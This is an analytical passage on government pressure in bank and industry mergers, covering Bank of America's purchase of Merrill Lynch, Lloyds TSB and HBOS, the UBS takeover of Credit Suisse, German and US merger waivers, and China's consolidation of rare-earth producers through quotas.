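The merger began as a private deal that the two companies negotiated over the weekend of 13 and 14 September 2008, when Merrill was unlikely to survive another week alone. Bernanke (2009), in *Acquisition of Merrill Lynch by Bank of America*, said that he had no role in arranging it and that the Federal Reserve (the Fed) had promised no money. Shareholders of both companies approved the merger on 5 December, and it was due to close on 1 January.

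Merrill's losses then grew quickly. In early December Bank of America expected Merrill to lose about $9 billion in the fourth quarter, a forecast that included a cushion for bad news. On 14 December the bank's finance chief, Joe Price, told Lewis that the figure had reached $12 billion. The loss eventually passed $15 billion.

Lewis asked lawyers whether the bank could withdraw under the material adverse change clause. Such a clause lets a buyer refuse to complete a merger if the target's business suffers serious harm between signing and closing. O'Reilly's *Bank of America/Merrill* reproduces the wording, in which Merrill stated that since 27 June 2008 nothing had happened that had, or would reasonably be expected to have, a "material adverse effect" on its finances or business. If that was no longer true at closing, Bank of America did not have to complete the purchase.

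But the clause had exceptions. Paulson testified that one covered changes in market conditions (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Bank of America and Merrill Lynch*, 2010). Merrill could therefore argue that it had lost money because markets had collapsed, a risk the buyer had accepted. Paulson also said that no Delaware court had yet let a company use such a clause to escape a merger.

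### What Paulson and Bernanke told the bank

On 17 December Lewis told Paulson that the bank was seriously considering invoking the clause. Paulson asked him to come to Washington that evening, where Paulson and Bernanke urged him to do nothing until they had talked again.

Bernanke gave three reasons against withdrawing. Withdrawing might set off a wider panic that would hurt Bank of America as well as Merrill. It would also make investors doubt the bank's judgment, since its managers had praised the deal for three months. Finally, the bank would probably lose in court, and might then have to pay heavy damages or buy Merrill after the dispute had ruined it.

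Lewis still wanted to withdraw when he phoned Paulson on Sunday 21 December. Lewis recalled Paulson saying that the government would remove the board and management if the bank invoked the clause, or perhaps if it only intended to. Paulson largely confirmed this to Cuomo's office and remembered Lewis replying, "that makes it simple. Let's deescalate."

The next day Lewis told the board that he would not use the clause. The minutes record both the warning about removal and a promise of government help to offset Merrill's losses. The officials could not finalise that help before 1 January, so the bank had to close the merger first and rely on their promise that the money would come by 20 January.

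The power to remove directors belonged to the Fed, which supervised the bank, and not to Paulson's Treasury. Federal banking law lets a supervisor remove directors and officers for conduct such as unsafe practices or breaches of duty, though they can demand a hearing. Invoking a contract clause on legal advice probably would not have qualified, and the Fed probably could not have replaced a whole board within days. But a supervisor can also influence a bank less formally. In June 2009, Bernanke told Congress that the Fed had since required Bank of America to look at its top management and that the bank had changed its board (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, *Bank of America and Merrill Lynch*, 2009).

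### The aid and what shareholders did not know

On 16 January 2009 the government announced it would put another $20 billion of capital into Bank of America. It also proposed to guarantee the bank against losses on a pool of assets worth about $118 billion. The two sides never completed the guarantee, and the bank later said it no longer needed one. In all, the bank received $45 billion from the rescue fund, according to PBS (2009).

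Shareholders had voted without knowing how badly Merrill was doing, although Cuomo found that some Bank of America executives already knew about part of the extra losses. The bank also did not tell shareholders until mid-January that it had considered withdrawing from the merger, that officials had pressed it to continue, or that it expected more public money.

Lewis blamed Paulson for some of this silence. He testified that when he asked Paulson to put the promise of aid in writing, Paulson told him, "We do not want a public disclosure." Paulson said he had only explained that the Treasury would have to publish any letter it sent. The bank itself seems to have been happy to keep quiet, since Lewis described disclosure in a 22 December email to the board as something "which, of course, we do not want". Officials could not have caused the silence before the shareholder vote, because the bank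 first approached them twelve days after the vote.

Investors represented by the law firm Kaplan Fox (2010) sued, accusing Lewis and Price of concealing Merrill's losses, its $3.6 billion in executive bonuses and the bailout. In 2010 the bank paid $150 million to settle a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces disclosure rules. In 2012 it agreed to pay investors $2.43 billion. Lewis settled with New York's attorney general in 2014 for $10 million and a three-year ban from running public companies. These cases concerned what the bank had hidden, and the officials who pressed it to close the merger paid nothing.

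### Threat or supervisory advice

Paulson told Congress that he had been explaining the Fed's powers to Lewis, not threatening him. In his view, withdrawing from the merger would have shown a "colossal lack of judgment", and it would have been irresponsible for a supervisor to leave managers in place after such a mistake.

Bernanke denied telling the bank that the Fed would act against its board, or asking anyone else to say so. Cuomo reported in his letter that Paulson had made the threat at Bernanke's request. Paulson later said that the words were his own and reflected what he understood to be the Fed's strong opposition. He said the Fed had claimed a legal privilege that kept him from describing his talks with Bernanke to Cuomo's office.

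An email from Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, makes Bernanke's position harder to defend. After a long talk with Bernanke, Lacker wrote that Bernanke planned to make clear that if the bank used the clause and then needed assistance, "management is gone". Bernanke said he could not remember the details but pointed out that Lacker had described the consequences of needing a rescue.

Replacing a bank's managers is an ordinary condition of a rescue if the bank pulls out of a merger, fails and asks for public money, but replacing them simply for pulling out is a penalty. Lewis's testimony and the board minutes both describe the penalty, and Paulson's account is close to theirs. Judged against what would normally happen, this was a threat, because a bank in good standing can usually bring a doubtful contract claim without losing its board.

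It is less clear that the threat changed the outcome. According to the minutes, it did not influence the board. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Lewis told Congress it was not the deciding factor. In his deposition, he said the seriousness of the threat had convinced him that officials really feared for the financial system. But he and the directors had a strong reason to give these accounts, because admitting they had acted to keep their seats would have helped shareholders sue them. Lewis also testified that he felt he had no choice, and that before the call he still thought using the clause was the best course.

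Lewis may also have been bluffing. Bernanke suspected that he was using Merrill's losses as a bargaining chip, and Fed analysts thought he should have foreseen them. Representative Dennis Kucinich told the June hearing that Lewis had asked for $13 billion in new cash, which was less than he got. Edolphus Towns, who chaired the House committee, first called the merger a shotgun wedding but by July thought it more like a "marriage of convenience".

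The merger probably still counts as compelled, because of its terms. Lewis told his board on 30 December that without the officials' warnings about the financial system, the bank would have invoked the clause and tried to renegotiate. Even a weak legal claim has bargaining value. For example, a 10% chance of avoiding a $12 billion loss is worth $1.2 billion before legal costs. But Lewis had also written that a delay of a couple of months "could well have cost more than the repricing would have saved". The $20 billion was an investment that the bank was expected to repay, so nobody knows how much of the lost bargaining value it made up for.

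### Persuasion and coercion in US law

US courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion mainly in free speech cases. The leading recent case concerns Maria Vullo, who regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun rights group, alleged that Vullo had offered to go easier on the insurance market Lloyd's of London over unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups.

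In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA had a plausible claim. Officials may criticise a group and urge companies to drop it, but they may not threaten companies in order to punish or suppress the group's speech. Courts consider all the circumstances to decide whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct as a threat of adverse government action. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rules in NRA v. Vullo* explains that an official can coerce even without the power to carry out the threat.

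The justices had to assume that the allegations were true, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Unanimous Court Sides with the NRA in Free Speech Case* (2024), so their ruling did not establish what Vullo had done. In 2025 the federal appeals court in New York held that Vullo was immune from the claim anyway, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

Paulson's call would probably meet the test for a threat, because he told the head of a regulated bank that its supervisor could remove him. It would not matter that the power belonged to the Fed. But the Vullo rule protects speech, and Paulson wanted the bank to complete a purchase. Sperry and Lehmann (2024), in *Vullo and the Dangers of Government Coercion Over Speech*, see a wider danger in officials using valid regulatory powers to obtain what they could not order directly. A company facing such pressure over a merger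 would need another legal ground, such as a claim that the supervisor had exceeded its statutory powers.

### Why directors' duties did not stop the pressure

The directors' duties to shareholders seem to prevent them from accepting a huge loss to protect the financial system, and Bernanke agreed that a supervisor cannot force a company to act against its own interest for that reason alone. But he argued that a panic would also have hurt Bank of America. Lewis accepted this and said that the interests of the country and the bank's shareholders "intertwine". A supervisor can make the same argument to any bank large enough to suffer in a crisis.

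A threat also changes which decision is best for the company. Defying a supervisor can bring closer inspections, slower approvals and less help in an emergency, which directors may weigh as they would the loss of a public contract. Lewis conceded that closing the deal would hurt shareholders for two to three years but thought it would benefit them in the long run. The business judgment rule makes it hard for a court to reject such reasoning.

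The duty of loyalty should have caused more difficulty, because the directors' own seats were at stake. The board dealt with this by recording in its minutes that it would decide without regard to the threat. A shareholder could still have tried to prove otherwise, but shareholders did not learn of the threat until after the merger had closed.

### Why the pressure worked

Lewis believed the Fed could remove a bank's leaders, and he could not switch supervisors as a company might switch customers or lenders. He never asked Paulson what the warning meant because, he said, it was "pretty clear". This kind of pressure is likely to be weaker outside banking, since few other companies have a regulator that can dismiss their directors.

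The signed agreement probably mattered even more. Bernanke testified that in September the government had no legal authority to make Lewis buy Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that failed that month. By December Lewis had agreed to buy Merrill and his shareholders had approved it, so officials only had to stop him from backing out. If Bank of America did nothing, the merger would close on 1 January. US officials had no such agreement to enforce when they tried and failed to bring the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC into Intel in 2025.

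Secrecy kept other people from interfering. Paulson said he had not kept the SEC's chairman informed of the talks, and Lewis said he had not told Merrill that he was thinking of withdrawing. A new price would have required another shareholder vote, with the losses disclosed. Shareholders learned about the losses and the aid only on 16 January, two weeks after the merger took effect.

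## Setting aside competition law and shareholder votes: bank rescues in 2008 and 2023

Bank of America's shareholders voted on buying Merrill Lynch, although nobody had told them about its latest losses. In 2023 Switzerland let UBS take over its rival Credit Suisse without a vote by either bank's shareholders. Britain kept the shareholder votes in 2008 but granted an antitrust waiver, changing its merger law so that Lloyds TSB could buy HBOS despite the likely harm to competition.

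### A new public-interest ground for Lloyds TSB

HBOS, based in Edinburgh, was Britain's largest mortgage lender. It depended on short-term borrowing from other financial firms, which became much harder after Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Lloyds TSB was financially stronger and had long wanted to expand in Britain, but in 2001 the government had blocked its bid for another mortgage lender, Abbey National, on competition grounds.

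On 18 September the two banks announced that Lloyds would pay 0.83 of its shares for each HBOS share. The offer was conditional on the government not sending the deal to the Competition Commission. The Commission's detailed inquiries took about 24 weeks, and HBOS might not have lasted that long.

Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a minister could override competition concerns only on a public-interest ground listed in the Act, such as national security. Financial stability was not listed, but the Act let a minister cite an unlisted ground while a merger was under consideration and ask Parliament to add it afterwards. The business secretary, John Hutton, cited financial stability on the day the merger was announced. Both houses of Parliament approved the addition in October, and it took effect on the 24th, according to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Merger Action Group v Secretary of State*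 (2008).

The Office of Fair Trading (OFT), which carried out the first stage of merger review, reported the same day. It found that the merger might substantially reduce competition in three of the about a dozen markets where the banks overlapped: personal current accounts, mortgages and, in Scotland, banking for small and medium-sized businesses. At this stage the OFT needed to find only a realistic prospect of harm, and it said a full inquiry might well reach a different answer.

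The minister had to accept these findings. He could clear the merger only if he believed that its benefits for financial stability outweighed the harm. Peter Mandelson, who had replaced Hutton, decided on 31 October that they did, relying mainly on advice from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the financial regulator. The Competition Commission therefore never investigated the merger, and nobody established how much it would reduce competition.

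### Why the court challenge failed

Six people in Scotland formed the Merger Action Group and challenged the decision on the last day the law allowed. All of them banked with HBOS and one owned shares in it. The tribunal thought their right to sue was "borderline" but let them proceed because the merger had aroused strong feeling in Scotland.

Their main argument was that the government had decided before Mandelson looked at the evidence. They quoted the chancellor, Alistair Darling, who had told BBC radio on the morning of the announcement, "We have made a decision that we will waive the competition requirements". Only the business secretary could lawfully make that decision, and the OFT had not yet begun its report.

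The tribunal dismissed the challenge on 10 December, two days before HBOS shareholders were due to vote. It accepted that the government had strongly favoured the merger from the start, but the legal question was whether Mandelson had decided for himself. An official's witness statement described how Mandelson had taken advice, spoken to the head of the OFT and considered whether the merger was still necessary. The group did not dispute the statement, and its lawyer conceded that there could be no challenge if Mandelson had really decided as it described.

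The tribunal could rule only on whether the decision was lawful, and the group had accepted that ministers were entitled to add the new ground. In Britain, at least, a government with a parliamentary majority and careful records can therefore waive competition rules in about six weeks with little legal risk.

### When public money joined the waiver

Nobody had yet compelled either bank to merge. Both boards had agreed to the deal, and the prime minister, Gordon Brown, said on 19 September that "it involves no government money".

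On 13 October 2008 the government announced £37 billion of capital for Royal Bank of Scotland and, "upon successful merger", HBOS and Lloyds TSB. The same day, Lloyds cut its offer by 27%, to 0.605 Lloyds shares for each HBOS share. If HBOS refused, it stood to lose both its buyer and the announced capital.

Whether this was coercion depends on what HBOS would have received by staying independent. The Merger Action Group argued that the new capital was a real alternative to the merger. The Treasury, the Bank of England and the regulator said HBOS needed both. The OFT had assumed that without a merger the government would support HBOS through the crisis, and that HBOS would then become independent again or be sold to a buyer with no competing business. If the OFT was right, the condition was a threat, because the government was withholding support that HBOS could otherwise have expected.

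HBOS shareholders had good reason to fear a state rescue. The government had already nationalised the mortgage lenders Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley, whose shareholders ended up with nothing. HBOS shareholders approved the merger, and it took effect in January 2009.

The pressure on Lloyds was weaker because it had wanted HBOS, but the deal turned out badly for its shareholders. HBOS lost £10.8 billion before tax in 2008. The state put £17 billion into the two banks and ended up owning about 43% of the merged company. Lloyds shareholders had voted without knowing that the Bank of England was secretly lending HBOS billions of pounds. In 2019 the High Court held that Lloyds's directors should have disclosed this support but rejected the shareholders' claim for damages because they had not shown that disclosure would have stopped the merger.

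The waiver also did not bind the European Commission, which had to approve large state aid. In November 2009 the Commission required Lloyds to sell a business with at least 600 branches and 4.6% of the market for personal current accounts. A planned sale to the Co-operative Bank collapsed in 2013, so Lloyds turned the branches into a separate bank, TSB, and began selling its shares to the public in 2014. This restored some of the lost competition more than five years after ministers had set aside competition law, which took them six weeks. The government sold its last shares in Lloyds in 2017.

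### Credit Suisse's last weekend

Credit Suisse had lost its customers' confidence after years of scandals and losses, and withdrawals sped up when several American banks failed in March 2023. Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *B-2334/2023* (2025), a judgment of Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court, gives the official chronology. The Swiss National Bank, the country's central bank, lent Credit Suisse about 48 billion Swiss francs (CHF) on Thursday 16 March and another CHF 20 billion on Friday.

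Meanwhile, the government, the Federal Council, used emergency powers in the constitution to issue an ordinance on Thursday, which it amended on Sunday 19 March. The ordinance let the two banks merge without their shareholders' approval, according to cdbf.ch's *Credit Suisse/UBS Merger*, a commentary on a later court case. Both boards still had to sign, so this was less coercive than the amalgamation that Britain's Parliament imposed on railways, but only those two small groups could refuse.

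UBS and Credit Suisse spent the weekend negotiating with the authorities and each other. Press reports put UBS's first offer at about CHF 1 billion. On Sunday evening the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, announced a merger priced at about CHF 3 billion, with shareholders receiving one UBS share for every 22.48 Credit Suisse shares. Credit Suisse's market value on Friday had been about CHF 7.4 billion.

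The state also offered UBS a great deal of support:

- The central bank could lend up to CHF 100 billion more with priority over other creditors if the borrower went bankrupt.
- It could lend a further CHF 100 billion with a federal guarantee.
- If UBS lost more than CHF 5 billion on a set of Credit Suisse's hard-to-value assets, the government would cover the next CHF 9 billion.

The lower house of parliament voted in April against the CHF 109 billion of federal guarantees. The vote had no effect, because a small parliamentary committee had already committed the money. UBS gave up the guarantees in August 2023 without claiming for any losses.

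The financial regulator, FINMA, also cleared the merger under competition law. The Swiss Competition Commission normally reviews mergers, but FINMA can take over when a bank's creditors need protection. FINMA let the banks complete the deal in June 2023 and finished its competition review a year later. It imposed no conditions, although the Competition Commission had advised a closer examination of several markets. The same regulator was therefore trying to rescue Credit Suisse and deciding whether the rescue would harm competition, whereas in Britain a competition authority had at least published its objections before the minister overrode them.

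### The bonds worth 16 billion francs

The largest transfer of value that weekend came from bondholders. Credit Suisse had issued Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which a bank can cancel in a crisis defined in the bond contract. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received CHF 3 billion, while FINMA ordered the bank to cancel AT1 bonds with a face value of about CHF 16.5 billion.

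At 16:24 on Sunday, Credit Suisse emailed FINMA to argue that the contractual conditions for the write-off were not met, because it was short of cash, not capital. It said the merger price did not account for the write-off, which would be "a gift of ca CHF 16bn" to UBS's shareholders. The bank added that the dispute was putting the whole transaction at risk.

FINMA replied two hours later that it would order the write-off if the bank did not carry it out at once, and Credit Suisse asked for a formal order. At 20:00 the Federal Council added an article to its ordinance that gave FINMA the power to require such write-offs. The order reached Credit Suisse at 22:01. FINMA maintained that existing banking law and the bond contracts also justified the order, but the timing suggests the authorities wanted a firmer legal basis than they had that afternoon.

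About 3,000 bondholders appealed, and the Federal Administrative Court revoked FINMA's order on 1 October 2025 (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). The court agreed with Credit Suisse's email that the bank had enough capital at the time and that the state's help was for liquidity, so the event that the contracts required for a write-off had not happened. It also found that no statute allowed the write-off and that the article added on Sunday evening was unconstitutional.

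The court did not decide whether the bondholders should get their bonds back. It suspended all the other cases later that month. FINMA's *BVGer B-2334/2023* (2025) lists the ruling as under appeal, and the Federal Supreme Court had not decided the appeal by late October 2026, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026).

That court has mostly supported the government in other cases about the rescue. *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, September 2026) describes a decision that upheld the use of emergency powers. In October the court ruled that the finance ministry had lawfully cancelled bonuses for Credit Suisse's senior managers. The lower court had held that the ministry could only suspend the bonuses during the rescue, but the Supreme Court found this reading of the law too narrow,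 Bilanz reported. Bonuses depend on a bank's success in a way that bonds do not, however, so the bonus ruling may be a poor guide to how the court views the write-off.

If the bondholders eventually win, UBS may have to honour the bonds, because it took over Credit Suisse's obligations. This would change the terms UBS agreed to, but it would not undo the merger.

### Did the Swiss government force the merger?

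A couple who had bought Credit Suisse shares days before the rescue sued the Swiss government, arguing in part that it had pressed the boards of Credit Suisse and UBS to sign. In May 2025 the Federal Supreme Court, relying on a parliamentary inquiry, found no evidence of such pressure. In its view the Federal Council had only mediated and coordinated, cdbf.ch reported.

The ruling does not settle whether the government compelled the merger. The couple had to prove that the government had breached a specific duty and so caused their loss. They had sold their shares on the market the day after the announcement. A government can breach no duty and still make a merger very hard to refuse. By that Sunday, Credit Suisse depended on loans from a central bank that wanted the merger, and the people involved agreed that the bank could no longer avoid bankruptcy or a state-led restructuring on its own.

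Like Chrysler's board, Credit Suisse's board therefore faced an alternative that was probably worse than the deal. UBS was healthy and could have refused, although a Credit Suisse collapse would have hurt it too, so the authorities had to attract UBS with guarantees and a low price.

The ordinance took away the shareholders' vote, and with it their bargaining power. The state also badly wanted to avoid a bankruptcy, so they could have threatened to vote no unless UBS paid more. CHF 3 billion still looks generous given that they might have received nothing in a bankruptcy. The one remedy they kept under ordinary merger law was a lawsuit in Zurich's commercial court over whether the exchange of shares was fair.

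### Ministerial authorisation in Germany

German law has a permanent procedure for waiving merger prohibitions. If the Federal Cartel Office prohibits a merger, the companies can ask the economics minister to allow it on the grounds that its benefits to the economy outweigh the harm to competition, or that an overriding public interest justifies it. Before the minister decides, the Monopolies Commission, an expert body, must give its opinion.

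E.ON, one of Germany's largest electricity companies, used this procedure to buy Ruhrgas, the country's largest gas importer. The Cartel Office prohibited the purchase early in 2002, and the Monopolies Commission advised against authorising it. E.ON argued that a stronger Ruhrgas would make Germany's gas supply more secure. The minister, Werner Müller, left the decision to his deputy, Alfred Tacke, because Müller had once worked for one of E.ON's predecessors. Tacke approved the merger in July 2002 on condition that the companies sell several shareholdings and auction some of their gas to competitors.

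Rival energy companies challenged the authorisation in a Düsseldorf court, which suspended it, partly because Tacke had not attended the hearing where he was supposed to listen to the parties. He held a new hearing and issued a stricter authorisation in September, but the court kept the suspension in place. This in effect gave the rivals a veto, and E.ON completed the purchase early in 2003 only after it had settled with all of them and they had withdrawn their complaints.

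The promised security did not last. E.ON later spun off the gas business as Uniper, which came to depend heavily on Russian gas. The German government had to nationalise Uniper in 2022 after Russia cut off supplies.

E.ON had asked for the waiver, and no official had pushed the company to merge with Ruhrgas. But the government had some leverage, because E.ON wanted the merger enough to accept Tacke's conditions. In 2016 another minister, Sigmar Gabriel, used the same power for a purpose unrelated to competition when he let the supermarket chain Edeka buy its smaller rival Kaiser's Tengelmann on condition that it protect jobs.

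### National security and US antitrust

American law has no equivalent procedure. A president who wants a merger to go ahead mostly has to rely on the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission choosing not to sue. States and private companies can still bring their own cases.

*How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* (2020) examines eleven episodes since 1916 in which security or foreign policy affected American antitrust enforcement. O'Keefe, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, distinguished direct from indirect uses of antitrust law with the example of a company that sells guns and butter and wants to buy another butter maker. The government uses antitrust law indirectly if it holds up that purchase as leverage to get cheaper guns.

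O'Keefe found only one case in which the US government took a tougher line for such an unrelated reason. In 1953 it postponed a suit against the United Fruit Company, while Guatemala's left-wing government was seizing the company's land there. After a US-backed coup removed that government in 1954, US officials wanted to show that they did not serve United Fruit, so the suit went ahead. The example is imperfect because the Justice Department had originally prepared the case on ordinary competition grounds.

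Security concerns have much more often softened antitrust enforcement. President Franklin Roosevelt suspended most antitrust cases during the Second World War, and in 1984 President Ronald Reagan stopped an investigation of transatlantic airlines that had angered Britain. But Reagan also let the Justice Department break up the telephone company AT&T over his defence secretary's objections. From the 1970s on, economic arguments prevailed in two of the three cases where they conflicted with security, though three cases are too few to show much of a trend. Threats made in private may have left no record, so the count of one, United Fruit, is probably a minimum.

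The clearest bargain over a waiver came in the early 1950s, when Washington wanted the big American oil companies to join a consortium that would restart Iran's oil exports. The companies were reluctant because they already had enough oil elsewhere. They said they would take part only for national security, and they insisted on antitrust immunity for producing the oil. The Justice Department agreed and dropped the parts of a pending suit that concerned production and refining. The case shows that companies can demand a waiver in return for doing what a government wants, although the consortium was not a merger.

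National security also came up in a case against the chip designer Qualcomm. In 2019 an appeals court paused an order against the company, partly because of warnings from the defence and energy departments. The same court ruled for Qualcomm in 2020 on ordinary competition grounds.

### When denying a waiver gives leverage

A competition-law waiver alone cannot compel an unwilling company to merge. Removing the shareholder vote, however, lets a merger go ahead without the consent of the company's owners. Credit Suisse's shareholders were forced into a merger this way in 2023, whereas HBOS's shareholders voted on theirs in 2008.

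Refusing a waiver hurts a company that wants to merge, so a government can use the threat of refusal to influence the terms. It can demand conditions that cost the company up to what the merger is worth to it. It can also choose the partner. If a failing bank has three possible buyers, all of which would raise competition problems, the minister can leave it with one by granting a waiver only for that buyer.

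A government could get a company to accept a merger it does not want by making it a condition of approving one it does want. Suppose a large company expects to gain $500 million by buying a competitor and to lose $200 million by taking over a struggling firm that ministers want to save. If the government will approve the first purchase only if the company makes both, the company has reason to agree, because it still expects to gain $300 million overall. This condition is a threat if regulators would ordinarily have allowed the first purchase, and an offer if they would have blocked it.

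No case here followed that pattern exactly. It would be hard to carry out in the United States, where a court would expect the government to prove that the first purchase harmed competition. The threat of a long lawsuit might be enough, though, since merger agreements have deadlines and a buyer's financing can expire.

This leverage disappears once the government has committed itself. Brown said that ministers had "insisted on assurances" from Lloyds about mortgage lending, so they did obtain something. But Darling promised the waiver on the radio before the OFT had identified any problems for Lloyds to fix. The Merger Action Group claimed that this was why Lloyds never offered the OFT any remedies. Lloyds denied it, and the tribunal did not need to decide. Ministers could hardly have left the waiver in doubt in any case, because depositors and lenders were watching HBOS, and uncertainty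 about the merger might have caused the collapse it was meant to prevent.

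## Licences, quotas and export permissions: China's rare-earth producers

Refusing a company an antitrust waiver does less damage than refusing it a licence to operate, because without a licence it can lose its whole business and not just a merger it wanted. China used this power in the 2010s to bring a scattered rare-earth industry under a few state-owned groups. The government stopped giving production quotas to companies outside the groups, so a private mine or smelter had to join a group, sell to one, close or break the law.

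Rare earths are 17 metallic elements used in strong magnets, catalysts and many other products. They occur mixed together in ore, so a smelting and separation plant has to turn the mined ore into individual compounds. In 2010 China produced about 97% of the world's supply. Its biggest producer was a state-owned company at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, but many small mines and smelters worked the clay deposits of the south.

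### How a quota pushes a company to sell

China introduced export quotas in 1999, mining quotas in 2006 and quotas for smelting and separation in 2007. A quota is meant to limit output, but whoever hands it out also decides which companies may produce.

Suppose a private smelter is worth $10 million to its owner with a quota and $1 million as scrap without one. If the ministry does not renew the quota, a group with quota to spare can offer $2 million, and the owner is better off accepting. Two such groups might bid the price up towards $10 million, but in many provinces a single group dominated production.

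The owner could also keep the smelter running illegally. If that would bring in $4 million before inspectors shut the plant, the group has to offer more than $4 million. Weak enforcement therefore keeps small producers in business and makes them more expensive to buy.

Measured against what would normally happen, the prospect of losing a quota was a threat to a company that had held one for years, because it could expect to keep it. A mine that had never had a quota could lose only the tolerance of local officials, although in some places that had been quite dependable.

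### The 2011 plan

In May 2011 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for the industry to consolidate within two years. Three companies were to hold 80% of the market for heavy rare earths, the scarcer kind, according to Interfax's *State Council calls for consolidation of rare earth industry* (2011).

Officials complained that the small producers undercut one another. As a result, China exported about 17% more rare earths in 2009 than the year before but earned 35% less, according to Beijing Review (2011). Officials also complained about pollution. According to official figures from 2012, restoring land around the southern city of Ganzhou would cost $5.8 billion, while the city's rare-earth industry had averaged about $0.3 billion a year in profit.

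The State Council encouraged mergers and promised tougher environmental standards. Zong Zijiu, a professor quoted by Beijing Review, expected the standards to drive nearly 90% of the smaller companies out of the market after they had two or three years to improve. Entry conditions followed in 2012, according to a text circulated by Hong Kong's Trade and Industry Department. Companies had to pass an inspection by the environment ministry and appear on its public list. Officials were also to apply the conditions when deciding on land, credit and safety permits, so a company that failed to meet them could be refused those as well.

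Consolidation moved faster in Inner Mongolia. In June 2011 the industry ministry made the Baotou company the region's only rare-earth producer and gave 35 other companies until the end of the month to restructure or close, according to AP's *China plans restructure of rare earths industry* (2011).

### From 31 exporters to six groups

The number of companies with export quotas fell sharply and then rose again, while production quotas moved steadily towards six state-owned groups. The export figures below come from SteelHome (2011), International Business Times and Shine's *China's rare earth exports below quota*. The production figures come from SMM's *China Six Giants to Control 70% of Domestic Rare Earths Production Quotas* (2015) and *China Six Rare Earth Producers to Produce 99.9% of 1st Batch* (2016), and from Argus Media's *China allocates 1H RE quotas to six large groups* (2020).

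| Quota | Tonnes | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Exports, 2011 | 30,184 | 31 companies |
| Exports, first batch for 2012 | 10,546 | 11 companies |
| Exports, first batch for 2013 | 15,501 | 24 companies |
| Mining, 2015 | 105,000 | Six groups received 70% |
| Mining, first batch for 2016 | 52,500 | Six groups received 99.9% |
| Mining, first batch for 2020 | 66,000 | Six groups received all of it |

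Even the Baotou company was missing from the first export list for 2012. The list later grew to 24 companies, probably because more had passed their environmental inspections.

Export quotas were a poor tool for consolidation. China exported 16,265 tonnes in 2012, about half of what the quotas allowed, so the right to export was not especially scarce. The government abolished the export quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. It could keep the production quotas, which applied to domestic output.

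The jump from 70% to 99.9% in a single year may be slightly misleading, because different ministries issued the two quotas. But other evidence also shows the industry consolidating into the six groups. SMM (2016) reported that in February 2016 a vice minister, Xin Guobin, said the government would "in principle" approve no new mining or separation projects outside the groups. Only three of the six had finished absorbing other companies by then. *稀土行业发展规划（2016-2020年）* (2016), the Chinese government's five-year plan for the industry, reported that the number of smelting and separation companies had fallen from 99 to 59. The groups had absorbed 54 of the remaining 59, along with 22 of the country's 23 mines.

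Hundreds of privately owned firms joined the groups without being absorbed into them. The ministry gave each group a quota to divide among its members. For the owners of these firms, the change may have felt less like a merger than like gaining a powerful overseer, because they kept their plants but needed the group's permission to run them.

The state later merged some of the groups. The largest merger, described in IEA's *SASAC announcement on the establishment of China Rare Earth Group*, left four groups. By 2024, only two received quotas.

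### Local resistance and illegal mining

The government first proposed national rare-earth groups in 2002, but that plan failed. The State Council later aimed to finish consolidation by 2013, but it took about twice as long as planned.

Local governments were a large part of the problem. Many provinces disliked consolidation because they stood to lose jobs and tax revenue if they gave up their mines to a group based elsewhere. WilmerHale's *Chinese Government Plans Consolidation of Domestic Industry* attributes the slow progress to resistance from companies and "the various government interests behind them". In January 2013 twelve central government departments jointly called for faster mergers in rare earths and eight other industries. Until 2025, however, Beijing relied on the provinces to enforce the policy, because companies applied for quotas through their provincial government, which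 made the first check and then distributed what the ministry allowed.

Some local officials had a personal stake in illegal mining. In Anyuan, a county near Ganzhou, the Communist Party secretary received a 17-year prison sentence for letting relatives mine illegally. The party's anti-corruption agency said about 20 officials there took part in illegal mining and bribery.

Quotas also made illegal mining more profitable. After China cut its quotas in 2010, the export price of neodymium oxide, which is used to make magnets, rose from about $25 a kilogram to $340 by July 2011. A miner without a quota could sell at these prices and pay neither taxes nor clean-up costs. Small processors bought the ore for cash and passed it on to larger, licensed ones, where it became hard to tell from legal material.

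The best evidence of smuggling comes from other countries' customs records. In 2008 China's export quota was about 57,000 tonnes, but Europe, the United States and Japan recorded imports of about 71,000 tonnes from China.

Estimates of total illegal output differ widely. Adamas Intelligence, a consultancy, put it at about 30% of production between 2005 and 2012 and below 20% after 2014, which would mean consolidation worked. The industry analyst Dudley Kingsnorth put it at about 23% before 2013 and above 50% after 2017, which would mean consolidation mainly moved production out of sight. Nobody can observe this trade directly, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer. On either estimate, many producers refused all the lawful choices and stayed in business for years.

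### The rules since 2024

Recent rules are meant to make the quotas harder to evade. China's first comprehensive rare-earth regulations, *稀土管理条例* (State Council, 2024), declare that the resources belong to the state and allow only designated companies to mine, smelt or separate them. According to the IEA's *Regulations on the Management of Rare Earths*, recycling firms may not use mined material. This ban should make it harder to pass off illegal ore as scrap.

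In August 2025 three ministries published measures that removed the provinces from the quota process. Jamestown Foundation's *Rare Earth Regulation Shifts From Decentralized Planning to Centralized Control* compares them with the 2012 rules, which let any company that met four requirements apply for a quota. Companies can no longer apply. The ministries choose which companies receive quotas, give each an annual cap and bar all others, and the provinces only receive a copy of the decision.

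The measures also brought imported ore under the quotas, so smelters can no longer avoid them by buying ore abroad. By the 10th of each month, companies must report where their products go, according to RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore. RSIS still found illegal mining and weak enforcement of environmental rules.

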